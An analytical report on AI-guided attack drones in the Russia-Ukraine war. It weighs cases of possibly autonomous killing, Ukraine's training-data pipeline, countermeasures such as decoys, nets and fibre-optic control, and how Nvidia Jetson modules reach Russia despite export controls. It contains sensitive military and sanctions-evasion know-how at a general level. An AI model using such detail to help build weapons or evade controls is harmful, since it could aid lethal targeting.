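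If this is accurate, the test is a much clearer case of autonomous killing than the strike in Zaporizhzhia. But the evidence is weaker because it comes from one person, who is developing a 64-drone autonomous interception system and wants Ukraine to loosen its rules on such weapons. Kyiv hasn't confirmed the test. Reports of the results also differ, and dev.ua reports several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

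It is also unclear whether the autonomous drones killed the soldiers. According to a summary by AI Directory, pilots later flew other drones over the area and found "a couple" of bodies, and the team concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. This part of the front was heavily contested, so artillery or an ordinary FPV drone could have killed them instead. Pictures of the same ground taken just before the test would help, but none have been reported.

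The table compares the two cases, taking Kokhanovskyy's account and the Ukrainian investigators' findings as accurate.

| Question | Test near Bakhmut, 2024 | Zaporizhzhia strike, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did a drone without a pilot kill people? | Yes | Yes |
| What did people choose? | An area | A petrol station |
| What was left to the software? | Any target in the area | An object at the station, probably a propane tank |
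| Did the software select the people who died? | Probably | No, they were near the wall the drone hit |
| What is the evidence? | One manufacturer's account and a later look at the area | Wreckage, stored images and code |

Whether the Zaporizhzhia drone selected a target depends on whether its target was the station or a propane tank. If it was the station, people selected it and the software only decided which part to hit, much as a guided missile might aim for the centre of a building. If it was a propane tank, the software was meant to select it, and the drone meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon system.

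A practical test is what the drone would have done if it had strayed to another petrol station. If its software looked for tanks only within a few dozen metres of the planned coordinates, it was correcting its aim at a target people had chosen, but if it would have attacked any propane tank it came across, it was selecting targets. The code that investigators examined may contain a distance limit, but the public descriptions don't mention one.

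The people quoted in Kramer's article also describe the drone's role differently. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said, "Machines are making decisions to strike." Kushnikov's phrase "preprogrammed tool" suggests that the important decisions came earlier, when people chose the station and the types of object to attack. They may agree on how the drone works and differ only in which step they call the decision.

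The Bakhmut test doesn't have this ambiguity, because people chose only an area. But it may not have been the first case. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had attacked retreating fighters the year before with weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which could strike without a data link. The panel didn't establish that the drones had been in autonomous mode or had killed anyone. Under a looser definition, landmines would also count, and they have killed people whom no one selected for well over a century.

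The Zaporizhzhia strike is the best-documented case of deaths caused by a drone with self-targeting software, but it is not good evidence that the software selected those three people as targets. The Bakhmut test, if it happened as described, is a better candidate for the first time software selected and killed people.

The two cases also raise different legal concerns. At the petrol station, people had chosen a place with civilians around it, and they would be responsible for that choice even if a pilot had flown the drone. A drone with a detector for propane tanks also wouldn't break off an attack because people were standing beside one, unless its developers had trained the detector to recognise people and programmed the drone to stop. Near Bakhmut, the last human decision was the choice of area. A drone programmed to destroy everything there would also attack a medic or a soldier trying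 to surrender.

Some experts quoted by Kramer argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because a weapon that can detect its target may be safer than an unguided shell or bomb. This could be true of a system trained to recognise and avoid civilians, but the published descriptions of the Molniya's software mention only targets to attack.

Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal, which describes the Bakhmut test as a one-off. But Meduza reports that former defence minister Fedorov has said Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets on their own. It is unclear how those tests fit with the rules. Nobody has reported any deaths from the tests.

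## How quickly both sides change their software and defences

A recognition network like the Molniya's does not learn during flight, so defenders can make it less accurate by changing how their vehicles look. The attacker then needs new footage and a new model.

Ukraine's Avengers team, which builds the defence ministry's recognition models, faced this problem in its first year. It began as a group of volunteers in 2022, when Russian columns were driving across northern Ukraine. According to CSIS, it trained its first models on footage from fixed cameras along the main roads. After the Russians withdrew from the north, few of their vehicles passed the cameras, and the models became much less useful. The team then switched to drone footage, which shows vehicles from changing angles, at many sizes and often in poor quality.

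### From footage to a new model

Most of the team's footage now comes from Delta, the Ukrainian military's shared digital map of the battlefield. Operators watching live drone video in Delta can log a tank or an artillery strike with a screenshot, which is a convenient starting point for a training example.

The team uses only a small part of what the cameras record. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that the team's 5 million labelled frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights. If that means 20,000 to 90,000 flights, each contributed about 55 to 250 frames on average, while a 20-minute video at 30 frames a second has 36,000. This loses little information, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and many flights pass over empty fields.

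The videos also show how people react to drones. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's exclusive war data trains AI* mentions soldiers jumping aside and drivers swerving. Such footage can help developers of tracking software, which has to follow targets that try to escape.

Attack drones without a radio link send back no video. As they become more common, developers will get less footage of failed attacks and depend more on reconnaissance drones that watch from a distance.

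Next, people draw a box around each object and name it. The ministry had too few staff for this, so volunteers and private companies helped, and the Avengers team wrote common rules for them. Without such rules, some labellers might mark a burnt-out tank as "tank" while others left it out, and the network would train on contradictory examples. The rules also cover image resolution, the season and the data stored with each video, so the team can filter the collection, for example for winter footage from one type of camera.

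Labelling is the slow part of building such a collection but not of updating it. At one minute per frame, labelling 5 million frames takes about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of work for one person. Labelling 2,000 new frames of vehicles under a new kind of netting takes about 33 hours, or about a day's work for four people. The developers then train the existing model further on a mixture of new and old frames, because training it on only the new ones could make it worse at finding vehicles without nets.

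Using a separate small model for each camera makes some updates quicker. If a manufacturer changes its camera, only the model for that camera needs retraining. But a new kind of netting affects every model, so a team with 20 models has to retrain and test all 20.

### Testing on vehicles in disguise

Before loading the new model onto drones, developers need to know whether it is better than the old one. Testing it on footage like its training data can't show this, because the model can score well on one frame of a video if it was trained on the frame before, which shows the same tank in the same field.

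The Avengers team keeps a test set that doesn't overlap with the training data. For a model trained to find a certain Russian tank, the test set includes the tank in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes and beneath an anti-drone net. The team also uses the set to measure how often the model reports a tank that isn't there.

Such a test set can contain only disguises that someone has already filmed. The first sign of a new enemy disguise is usually that drones or analysts start failing to spot vehicles at the front. The team can add the disguise to the test afterwards, so the test is better at preventing repeat failures than first ones.

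### Who may train on the data

Drone manufacturers also need this data because their models run on the drones. During 2026 Ukraine gave them access through two platforms. The first was the Brave1 Dataroom, which runs on software from the American company Palantir and is open to Ukrainian developers who pass a security check, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. The Dataroom started with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets such as Shahed drones, for use in interceptors.

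More than 100 companies had access to Brave1 Dataroom by June (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*). By late November there were more than 130, and they had developed over 1,000 interception models. That is about eight per company, so many are probably successive versions or experiments, and the total doesn't show how many are in use on drones.

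The second platform is Avengers Labs, which the ministry opened to Ukrainian manufacturers in August. Companies that are under sanctions or have owners, managers or businesses tied to Russia can't join, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The ministry says a private company could hardly build a dataset of this size and quality. The ministry has an interest in promoting its platform, but 40 years of labelling work supports the claim.

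Foreign partners followed quickly. Britain signed an agreement in August, and up to 12 British defence companies may now train models on the platform, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*. Denmark joined on 18 November, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). Nine days later, Компьютерное Обозрение reported in *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей* that Ukraine would merge the two platforms. The merger should make it faster to update guidance software using combat video, because the footage and the interception models will be in one place.

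Partners work inside a protected environment and never receive the frames themselves. This makes leaks less likely, but developers who can't browse the data freely may find it harder to work out why a model keeps missing a certain vehicle.

The finished model is harder to protect, because the drone carries it over enemy territory and may come down intact. CSIS says Ukrainian developers encrypt their software for this reason. The Molniya's computer was not encrypted, and Ukrainian investigators say they could read its list of targets, from which an army can work out what to hide.

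### Retraining near the front in Russia

Russia has a system called Mushtra-E for retraining models near the units that use them. In principle, this saves the time needed to send footage to a distant centre and wait for a new model. If vehicles on one part of the front start carrying a new kind of net, the drones there could get an updated model before the rest of the army does.

A local team also has less data. A model retrained on one district's snowy fields may do worse in a town, and the team might not notice without a large independent test set. Ukraine's central collection covers more kinds of terrain and camouflage, but a local change may appear in only a few hundred of its millions of frames.

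Retraining near the front could also partly make up for Russia's lack, in 2025, of a shared system for storing and analysing front-line data. ISW thought then that Russia would need such a system before it could train its drones systematically. Ukraine already had one, called Delta. Russian state organisations had only a draft concept, the "Digital Sky of Russia", for connecting satellites, aircraft and drones in one network.

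Russia also learns from the front through private drone schools, where pilots try out new equipment during training and report problems directly to the engineers, according to a CSIS study of Russian drones. The study also finds that AI has matured fastest at companies with both civilian and military customers, because these companies have more varied data and can keep retraining their models.

### Weeks for a model, years for a fleet

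Published figures on the speed of adaptation measure very different things. The table lists them, including some from the cases described earlier.

| What changes | Time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zvook acoustic network | About a week | Collecting recordings of a new type of drone or missile |
| ZIR module | Several weeks to a month | Fitting a finished module to a new type of drone |
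| Enemy hardware | Weeks | Copying a design |
| Encrypted enemy software | Longer, with no figure | Developing an equivalent |
| Russian Tyuvik drone | About 11 months | From the first presentation to the start of serial production |
| TFL-1 module | About 21 months | From the first brigade's use to more than 70 units |

Zvook is a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, using neural networks similar to those used for images. When a new weapon appears, the team needs about a week to record enough of its sound, according to CSIS. The full cycle takes longer because the team must then train the model and update every station remotely.

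A drone's recognition model probably takes even longer to update. Microphones record a new type of drone whenever it passes, but soldiers try to keep a newly camouflaged truck out of view, so images of it are harder to collect. Zvook's stations are also fixed and connected to a network, whereas someone has to load the new model onto each drone. Most attack drones fly only once, so their software ages in storage. If a unit keeps a month's supply and nobody updates it, every drone it launches has a model at least a month old.

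Hardware changes can take years when the problem is in the drone's basic design. The American company Skydio first sent Ukraine its X2 drone, whose radio used fixed frequencies and was easy for Russia to jam. A software update could not replace the radio. Skydio's staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing the X10D, which resists jamming better.

Copying a design is quicker than inventing one, but adopting it on a large scale also requires factories, parts, money and trained crews. Formal approval seems to be a smaller obstacle, at least in Ukraine, which approved 140 uncrewed aircraft systems in the first nine months of 2024, or about one every two days.

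Reports of large numbers of AI-guided Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia came only about two months after the first reported AI-guided test flights. Adoption could be this fast because the airframe was already in mass production and Russia had been trying out self-targeting on the V2U, whose own versions had changed within months. The large numbers over one city may still be a small share of all Molniyas.

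### How defenders respond

Both armies set up inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, and camouflage their real equipment. CSIS reports that this confuses recognition software as well as people. It also reports, in the same study, that AI recognises decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. These findings can both be true, because a network may do well on disguises it was trained on and badly on new ones, but CSIS does not say how often either happens.

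The defence ministry says that software trained on the Avengers data detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time, which is the nearest thing to a measurement. The software analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month. The percentage depends on the total number of targets, and the ministry doesn't explain how it knows that total. If human analysts counted the targets, the total leaves out hidden vehicles that both they and the software missed, and the true rate is lower.

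The rate also depends on how many vehicles are hidden. Suppose the software finds 90% of vehicles in the open and 40% of camouflaged ones. If 60% of the vehicles are in the open, it finds 70% overall. If the enemy then hides more so that only 20% are in the open, it finds 50%. Retraining might raise the 40%. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* reports that new data improves detection in difficult conditions, but gives no figure for the improvement.

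Decoys are a different problem, because a network can work as trained and still label a good inflatable tank "tank". Heat can help distinguish decoys from real tanks. The thermal camera on Skydio's X10D measures temperatures, so an operator can judge whether a vehicle has been running recently. But a real tank that has stood all night is also cold, and the cheapest attack drones have no thermal camera.

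If there is one convincing decoy for every real tank and drones choose between them at random, half the drones will attack decoys and each hit on a real tank will cost twice as much. The 640 dollars per hit calculated for the TFL-1 would rise to 1,280 dollars, which is still very little compared with the price of a tank. Decoys may be more useful against scarce, expensive weapons than against cheap drones.

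Nets hide a vehicle's outline and can also stop a drone before it reaches the vehicle. Better recognition solves only the first of these problems for the attacker. A soldier can put up a net in hours, well before anyone can retrain a model. But every vehicle needs its own net, while one retrained model can serve every drone with the same camera.

Interceptor drones can stop an attack drone without fooling its software. They account for nearly 30% of Ukraine's aerial kills, with success rates as high as 95% when AI assists them, according to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* from UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state project. The 95% figure probably describes the best units or conditions. The defence ministry also says that one company can automate 95% of the interception process, but that figure is the share of the work done by software, not the hit rate.

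Targets should be easier to recognise in the air than on the ground. A Shahed has a distinctive shape and can't hide under trees, and few civilian aircraft fly over Ukraine during the war. However, speed makes steering harder, and clouds and darkness still hide the target from an ordinary camera.

### Steering through a cable

In 2024 both armies had a simpler way to counter jamming than onboard AI. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies. The cable carries the pilot's commands to the drone and video back, so radio jammers can't affect it. Armies have used wire-guided weapons for decades, and ISW does not consider the idea particularly sophisticated. But from mid-2024 Russia's fibre-optic drones hit Ukrainian armoured vehicles precisely and were simple enough to produce in quantity. In June 2025 Ukraine was still trying urgently to catch up with Russia.

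A fibre-optic cable protects the link throughout the flight, including before the pilot has marked a target, when lock-on cannot help. In the summer of 2024, the head of a Ukrainian drone company said that Russia was placing jammers along the front line instead of beside the targets, so pilots struggled to stay connected after launch. He or she also called the available guidance algorithms weak. In May 2025, a second manufacturer said that it was hard to get quadcopters with machine vision within range of a target.

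The drawback of fibre-optic cable is its weight. Ordinary telecoms fibre is a glass thread an eighth of a millimetre thick, with a plastic coating that doubles its width. Based on the densities of glass and plastic, a kilometre of it should weigh roughly 70 grams. Without the spool, the cable for a 10-kilometre flight would weigh about 0.7 kilograms, and for 20 kilometres about 1.4 kilograms. A drone that can lift 3 kilograms would use almost half its capacity on the longer cable. A 50-kilometre cable would weigh about 3.5 kilograms, which is the most a V2U can carry.

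The drone also can't fly farther than its cable reaches, and the cable can snag on trees or break. Each drone still needs its own pilot for the whole flight. A lock-on module weighs little, and software that can navigate and find targets removes the need for both the pilot and the cable.

Fibre-optic control and onboard software compete for resources because an army short of money, factories and trained crews has to choose what to build first. A Ukrainian company commander quoted by ISW said that his side was concentrating on fibre. That was a reasonable choice in 2025 for short flights through heavy jamming, because the pilot gets a clear picture until impact, can aim at the weak part of a tank and can still call off the attack. Fibre is a much worse option for targets 40 or 80 kilometres away, so onboard software has less competition there.

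Fibre-optic cable and lock-on software can also complement each other. A pilot flying by cable could use lock-on against a fast vehicle. The cable delivers clear video of the last few metres, which a jammed radio link often doesn't, so fibre-optic drones may be producing good training data for the software that could replace them.

### ISW's judgement, eighteen months later

On 2 June 2025 ISW concluded that neither army had used AI drones at scale and that promises of an immediate revolution were premature. It cited immature technology, Ukraine's shortage of investment, computing power and AI specialists, and the Russian state's ongoing takeover of the volunteer groups behind many of Russia's innovations. ISW expected ordinary FPV drones to still make up most of both fleets over the following months because they were cheaper.

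The 10,000 AI drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 were a tiny part of its drone production. One manufacturer complained that the technology was "raw". That might have reflected only its own product, but both armies' turn to fibre-optic drones shows that they had doubts about relying on machine vision.

By late 2026 terminal guidance had become a routine product. The Fourth Law's modules alone were going onto at least twice as many drones each month as Ukraine had begun buying in 2024. But most FPV drones may still lack terminal guidance. Short supply is a more likely reason than price, because the company says it can't meet demand and a module adds little to the cost of a drone.

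ISW also counted lock-on and navigation mostly as machine learning, and reserved "AI" for drones that identify and select targets by themselves, adapt to what happens or coordinate in swarms. By that definition, the change is at a much earlier stage. The V2U and the Molniya probably select targets by themselves on at least some flights, but nobody has published good evidence of a working swarm in combat.

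One statement from the Ukrainian ministry suggests that target selection may be more common than these cases imply. The ministry names two of the most common uses for models trained on the Avengers data. The first is terminal guidance after an operator has acquired a target. In the second, an uncrewed system enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry doesn't specify whether that means reporting the target, waiting for a person's approval or attacking.

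## The chips in the wreckage and the effort to control them

Every drone that runs an AI model needs an onboard computer, and Russia buys most of these computers abroad. Ukrainian military intelligence takes crashed Russian weapons apart and lists the parts on a website called War & Sanctions. The onboard computers fall into three tiers: hobbyists' boards such as the Raspberry Pi 4, Nvidia's older Jetson TX2, and its newer Jetson Orin family. The table gives the manufacturers' specifications and includes two computers from the Orin family.

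| | Raspberry Pi 4 | Jetson TX2 | Jetson Orin Nano kit | Jetson Orin NX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | Four cores at 1.5 to 1.8 GHz, no TOPS rating | 1.3 trillion decimal operations a second | 67 TOPS | 157 TOPS |
| Memory | 1 to 8 GB | 8 GB | 8 GB | 16 GB |
| Power draw | Up to about 15 W | 7.5 to 15 W | 7 to 25 W | 10 to 40 W |
| Price | $35 (1 GB), $84 (3 GB) | A few hundred dollars | $249 | About $600 in bulk at launch |
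| Found in | Geran-2, Geran-3 | ZALA 421-16E | Shahed-136 MS001 | S-71M missile |

The V2U and Molniya drones also carry Nvidia Orins. Nvidia's TOPS figures assume that half of a network's weights are zero and that the chip can skip them. The peak for an ordinary network is about half as high.

An onboard computer's power draw is a minor problem for a quadcopter. A 10-inch FPV drone uses several hundred watts to stay in the air, so a 25-watt computer shortens its flight by a few per cent. A small winged drone needs less power to fly, so the same computer uses a larger share of its battery.

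The price of the Orin Nano kit fell from 499 to 249 dollars, according to GFreeman's *NVIDIA Unveils New Jetson Orin Nano Super Developer Kit*. Raspberry Pi boards have become more expensive because AI data centres compete for the same memory chips. Raspberry Pi's *More memory-driven price rises* (2026) reports that some parts more than doubled in cost within a quarter. Raspberry Pi says it raised prices in February and April, in total by 40 dollars for the 4 GB version and 80 for the 8 GB one. Neowin's *Raspberry Pi prices surge by up to $60* notes that the 1 GB version stayed at 35 dollars in February.

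The memory shortage has also led Nvidia to bring forward the end-of-life dates of the TX2 and its successor, the Xavier, according to *Nvidia accelerates end-of-life for some Jetson AI processors due to memory shortages* (eSIM Studios, 2026). ZALA, whose 421-16E reconnaissance drone carried a TX2, may have to find old stock or redesign the drone around another module.

### What the cheap boards do

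The Telegram channel Polkovnik GSh, which is linked to Ukraine's armed forces, says Russia has bought more than 40,000 Raspberry Pi boards for its Geran drones. Litnarovych relays the claim in *British Raspberry Pi Found Powering Russia’s Geran Strike Drone Despite Santions* and dates the first use of the Raspberry Pi 4 to 2023. Russia built nearly 3,000 Gerans a month in 2025, according to The Kyiv Independent. At one board per drone, 40,000 boards would last about 13 months, so the number is plausible, but it comes from a single channel on one side of the war.

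A Raspberry Pi in the wreckage isn't evidence of AI. In the jet-powered Geran-3, the board is part of a "tracker", which could mean a device that follows a target or one that reports the drone's own position. According to heise online's *Russian jet kamikaze drone with Raspberry Pi 4*, Ukrainian intelligence didn't explain which sensors it reads. It more likely reports the drone's position, because Euromaidan Press' *Russia unleashes its Geran-5 air defense killer on Ukraine* lists a similar tracker next to mobile modems, and Litnarovych describes the Geran-2's boards as part of its telemetry.

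The board could still do more, since Molfar and AIN say that computers of this class already run terminal guidance and terrain matching. They cite the Jetson Orin for finding and classifying targets.

The reconnaissance version of the Molniya carries two cheap computers. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence* (2025), they are a Raspberry Pi 5 and a Chinese mini PC that has the Russian brand name Raskat and runs licensed Windows 11.

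### The Shahed MS001

In June 2025 Ukrainian forces shot down an unusual Shahed-136 in the Sumy region. War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025) identifies its computer as a Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit, a product for people trying out the technology. UNN's *The HUR showed the innards of the modernized Shahed-136 with a camera* reports that the materials and layout pointed to Iranian manufacture. The drone also had an infrared camera, a jam-resistant satellite receiver and a radio modem.

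Ukrainian officials and analysts disagree about what this Shahed can do. Major General Vladyslav Klochkov called it a "digital predator" that finds targets, picks the most valuable one and strikes without outside commands, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Ukraine's military intelligence service more cautiously said the module compares the camera picture with uploaded models to correct the aim or select a target automatically. Polkovnik GSh described only terminal guidance and compared the module to a missile's seeker head, according to UAS Vision's *Russia’s New AI Shahed‑136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor*.

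The published hardware fits all three descriptions. A detector with a ranked list of classes could pick "the most valuable" target. Nobody has published the drone's software, which would show whether it has such a list. The modem could carry video or commands, so Klochkov's claim that the drone acts without outside commands describes at most one way of flying it.

The S-71M Monochrome cruise missile, which Russian jets launch from up to 300 kilometres away, also contains an Nvidia Jetson. Ukrainian intelligence identified 35 electronic parts in the missile, some of them foreign, and said the Jetson "may indicate" the use of AI, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026). HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* (2026) cites analysts who think the Jetson processes images from a Chinese camera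 unit and corrects the missile's aim.

### Where 705 parts came from

CSIS used the War & Sanctions database to work out which countries' companies make this hardware. In January 2026 the database listed more than 5,350 parts from all kinds of Russian weapons. CSIS selected the 705 drone parts that could support AI, which included 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors.

Companies headquartered in the United States account for about 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory and 38% of the sensors, or roughly 390 of the 705 parts. Swiss companies account for more than a fifth of the processors, and Chinese companies account for less than 9% of all the parts.

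The location of a company's headquarters doesn't show where its parts are made or who sold them to Russia. Nvidia is based in California, but Samsung makes the Orin's chip in South Korea. In *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile*, Dovhaniuk cites the database to say that the missile's module was made in the United States, but the database's country field lists where the manufacturer has its headquarters.

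This count also understates China's importance. The V2U's Orin sits on a Chinese board, and CSIS calls China the main channel through which Western components reach Russia. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (2025) found that Russian developers increasingly relied on Chinese components to add AI to drones. Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Finds Extensive Western Components in Russian Geran-4 Drone* reports that most of the parts Ukrainian intelligence identified in the Geran-4 are Chinese-made. That count includes parts unrelated to AI, so it doesn't contradict CSIS's.

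The database isn't a random sample either. Investigators can examine only the drones that Ukraine recovers in good enough condition, and they have reason to look hardest at new types. The records also don't show how many weapons carried a part. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the database had 6,377 component records on 13 November 2026, nine of them for Nvidia products. Those nine records could stand for a few dozen computers or several thousand. They don't include the Molniya, although its Orin is the best documented of all.

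Most of the 465 processors are probably not AI accelerators. CSIS counted every processor that could in theory support AI functions, and the nine Nvidia records would make up only 2% of the total even if all of them were included. The large Swiss share probably comes mainly from STMicroelectronics, a Geneva company whose microcontrollers run motors and read sensors. Heise names several of these microcontrollers in the Geran-3, including the STM32F103. The common version of that chip has about 20 kilobytes of working memory, while a single colour frame at YOLOv5's usual size takes up 1.2 megabytes, 60 times as much.

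The 57% figure is therefore good evidence that Russian drones depend on American electronics in general, but it is little help in estimating how many of them can recognise a target.

### Which rules apply to a Jetson

*Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* (Shilov, 2026) reports that export controls cover AI accelerators but not hardware that runs models locally. This is true of the American limits on powerful chips, but exports to Russia face much broader restrictions.

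US limits on powerful chips depend on a score, which the Commerce Department calculates by multiplying a chip's speed in TOPS by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Under the October 2023 rule, controls start at 1,600 for the most densely built chips and at 4,800 for any chip. Nvidia rates the Orin NX at a peak of 157 TOPS with 8-bit numbers, so it scores at most 1,256. The older TX2i, a ruggedised TX2, was also outside the US limits on chips for China, where researchers used one to control a hypersonic engine, according to TweakTown's *Scientists are now using cheap NVIDIA chips to control hypersonic weapons*.

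The restrictions on Russia cover far slower electronics. The United States and its allies keep a Common High Priority List of goods that Russia's arms industry needs, and the US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced sanctions on producers, exporters and importers of such goods, including microelectronics. In February 2025 the EU added drone-guiding controllers to its list of restricted goods, according to the legal text on EUR-Lex. It also listed companies outside Russia that help Russia evade the restrictions.

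A shop in Istanbul or Shenzhen can usually sell a Jetson module to a student without a licence. The sale is illegal under American rules if the seller knows the module is going on to Russia, but a smuggler's order may look the same as a student's.

### How a module reaches Russia

Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in 2022. The Orin NX came out a year later, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*, so the module in the S-71M missile can't be from a pre-war stockpile.

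The module's exact age is unclear, because DroneXL dates it to March 2025 and HotHardware to October 2025. They may be reading the same date code differently. "2510" could mean October 2025, but chipmakers often mark parts with the year and week, which would make it the tenth week of 2025, beginning on 3 March. If March is right, at most 17 months passed between the module's manufacture and Ukraine's recovery of the missile, including the time Russia needed to build and launch it.

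TechSpot reports that smugglers relabel the hardware as consumer gadgets and ship it in small parcels through shell companies in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore and Turkey. According to Jackson, Reuters used customs data to trace about $17.6 million of Nvidia goods, including TX2 systems, through Hong Kong sellers in the last five months of 2023.

In December 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle published a longer investigation of customs records. Yle found that more than 300 companies had sold Nvidia products worth over 100 million euros to Russian buyers since February 2022, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*. Most of the goods were already on American or European sanctions lists.

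Most of the sellers appear in the records only once, so blacklisting a company after its only sale doesn't stop the next sale, which another company makes. TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026) reports that nearly 80 of the sellers have been on US or EU sanctions lists, which leaves more than 220 that haven't.

The true total is probably much higher than Yle's count. In 2024 an Indian pharmaceutical company sent Russia 1,111 Dell servers worth about 300 million dollars, nearly all of them with Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. This was legal under India's trade rules, according to TechSpot. These servers alone cost almost three times as much as everything Yle counted, so Yle probably left out Nvidia chips inside other companies' products. If so, its count would also miss a Jetson on a Chinese board.

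Drones need only a small part of this trade. At Beskrestnov's highest estimate of V2U flights, they would use 1,500 Orins a month, worth about 370,000 dollars at the price of the Nano kit, while Yle's total works out at about 1.9 million dollars a month. The modules are also easy to carry. Each is smaller than a bank card, and a thousand without packaging would fit in a suitcase.

### What Nvidia promises

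Nvidia's public position has shifted slightly. In 2025 it told Tom's Hardware that if any Jetson distributor broke US export controls, "we will cut off their supply". In August 2026 it spoke of "appropriate action" against customers who broke the rules, and pointed to the trade in used modules.

Some of the modules may well be second-hand. But a module made in 2025 had little time to be resold before Russia built it into a missile, so it may have come new from a distributor or an ordinary shop. A serial number should let Nvidia identify the distributor it shipped the module to, even if it can't trace the module further. Nvidia didn't answer when Yle asked how it keeps its products from reaching Russia.

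### Do the controls make a difference?

The case for controls is that Russian drones would be less capable without Western parts. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* argues that these parts give the Lancet targeting abilities it wouldn't otherwise have. If so, controls could help even if some parts still get through, by making them more expensive and slower to get.

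A higher chip price matters more for cheap drones than for expensive ones. If smuggling tripled the price of an Orin from 250 to 750 dollars, a basic Molniya with an Orin would cost about 1,050 dollars instead of 550, and Russia could buy only about half as many for the same money. A Geran-5, at about 50,000 dollars, would cost only about 1% more. Heise reports that the Geran-3's jet engine alone costs over 10,000 dollars, far more than any of these computers.

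There is some evidence that fear of prosecution can disrupt supply. RBC-Ukraine reported on an investigation by Gamers Nexus, a technology outlet, into a network that sent H100 and H200 chips to Russia through China. When the Chinese middlemen ran short, they tried to order from an American company, which refused because it risked criminal charges. But those are expensive data-centre chips, and a seller has more reason to question an order for a rack of them than an order for a 249-dollar kit.

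Heise, by contrast, concludes that the restrictions have no effect. Its best argument is that Russian engineers chose the Raspberry Pi even though Chinese companies sell similar boards, probably for less. If they were worried about losing access to Western parts, they would have switched. Heise suspects they value the Raspberry Pi's long-term software support.

This shows that the controls hadn't forced Russia to give up Western boards, but not what Russia paid for them or how long it waited. Official trade figures don't reliably show either. Russian customs recorded a 95% fall in Intel processor imports in 2024, yet the Russian computer maker Rikor told reporters that it had bought about 30% more processors than the year before, according to TechSpot.

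Requiring a licence for every Jetson sold worldwide would burden schools, factories, robotics companies and Ukraine's own drone makers. Cutting off China would be even harder. Heise points out that Western chipmakers need the Chinese market and that China could retaliate by withholding components and raw materials.

Since the Jetson finds of August 2026, neither the United States nor the EU appears to have introduced a rule aimed at these modules. Authorities are still pursuing individual sellers. Luminor, one of the two Finnish companies in Yle's investigation, supplied Nvidia chips at least once to a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions, and Luminor's chief executive is charged with violating those sanctions. The other company, Finnlife, handled the logistics of a shipment from Turkey. Its owner denies breaking any rules.

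### Chinese and Russian substitutes

If Western boards became scarce, Russia could replace the cheapest ones almost at once. The Geran-5 K5-K already runs terrain matching on a Chinese Coke Pi board. In July 2025, Ukrainian intelligence described a reconnaissance and decoy drone made entirely of Chinese parts, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update July 25, 2025* (2025).

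The Orin is harder to replace, but a substitute doesn't need to match its computing power. The RK3588, a chip from the Chinese company Rockchip that hobbyists can buy on a small board, has an AI unit rated at 6 TOPS. That is less than a tenth of the Orin Nano's rating, but 20 times the 0.3 TOPS that a small recognition network needs for live video. Russian developers would have to convert their networks for the new chip and test them again, but this would delay them only once, not for every drone.

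Russia is much further from making such chips itself. Its draft strategy for uncrewed aviation calls for domestic flight controllers and navigation modules, according to CSIS. But Mikron, its leading chipmaker, works at around 90 nanometres, a level the industry's leaders reached in about 2004. Samsung makes the Orin at 8 nanometres. For now, a Russian replacement for the Jetson would probably be a Chinese computer with a Russian label, like the Raskat in the Molniya.

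## How much computation the models take

Neither Russia nor Ukraine has published how much computation it uses to train its drone models. But CSIS identified the V2U's network as YOLOv5, and YOLOv5's developer, Ultralytics, publishes enough detail for an estimate. The estimate should show roughly how much computation the training takes, but it could be well off for any particular drone, because weapon developers can change the network and train it on their own images.

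The numbers are long, so they appear here as powers of ten. 10¹⁵ is a million billion, and 10¹⁸ is a thousand times more.

### Training a detector from scratch

YOLOv5 comes in several sizes. A forward pass, the computation that analyses one image, takes about 16.5 billion operations in the small version and about 206 billion in the largest for an image of 640 by 640 pixels.

Training on an image takes about three times as many operations as running the network on it. The program first runs a forward pass to get the network's answer. It then works backwards through the layers, calculating at each one how the error depends on the layer's weights and on its inputs. Across all the layers, each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass.

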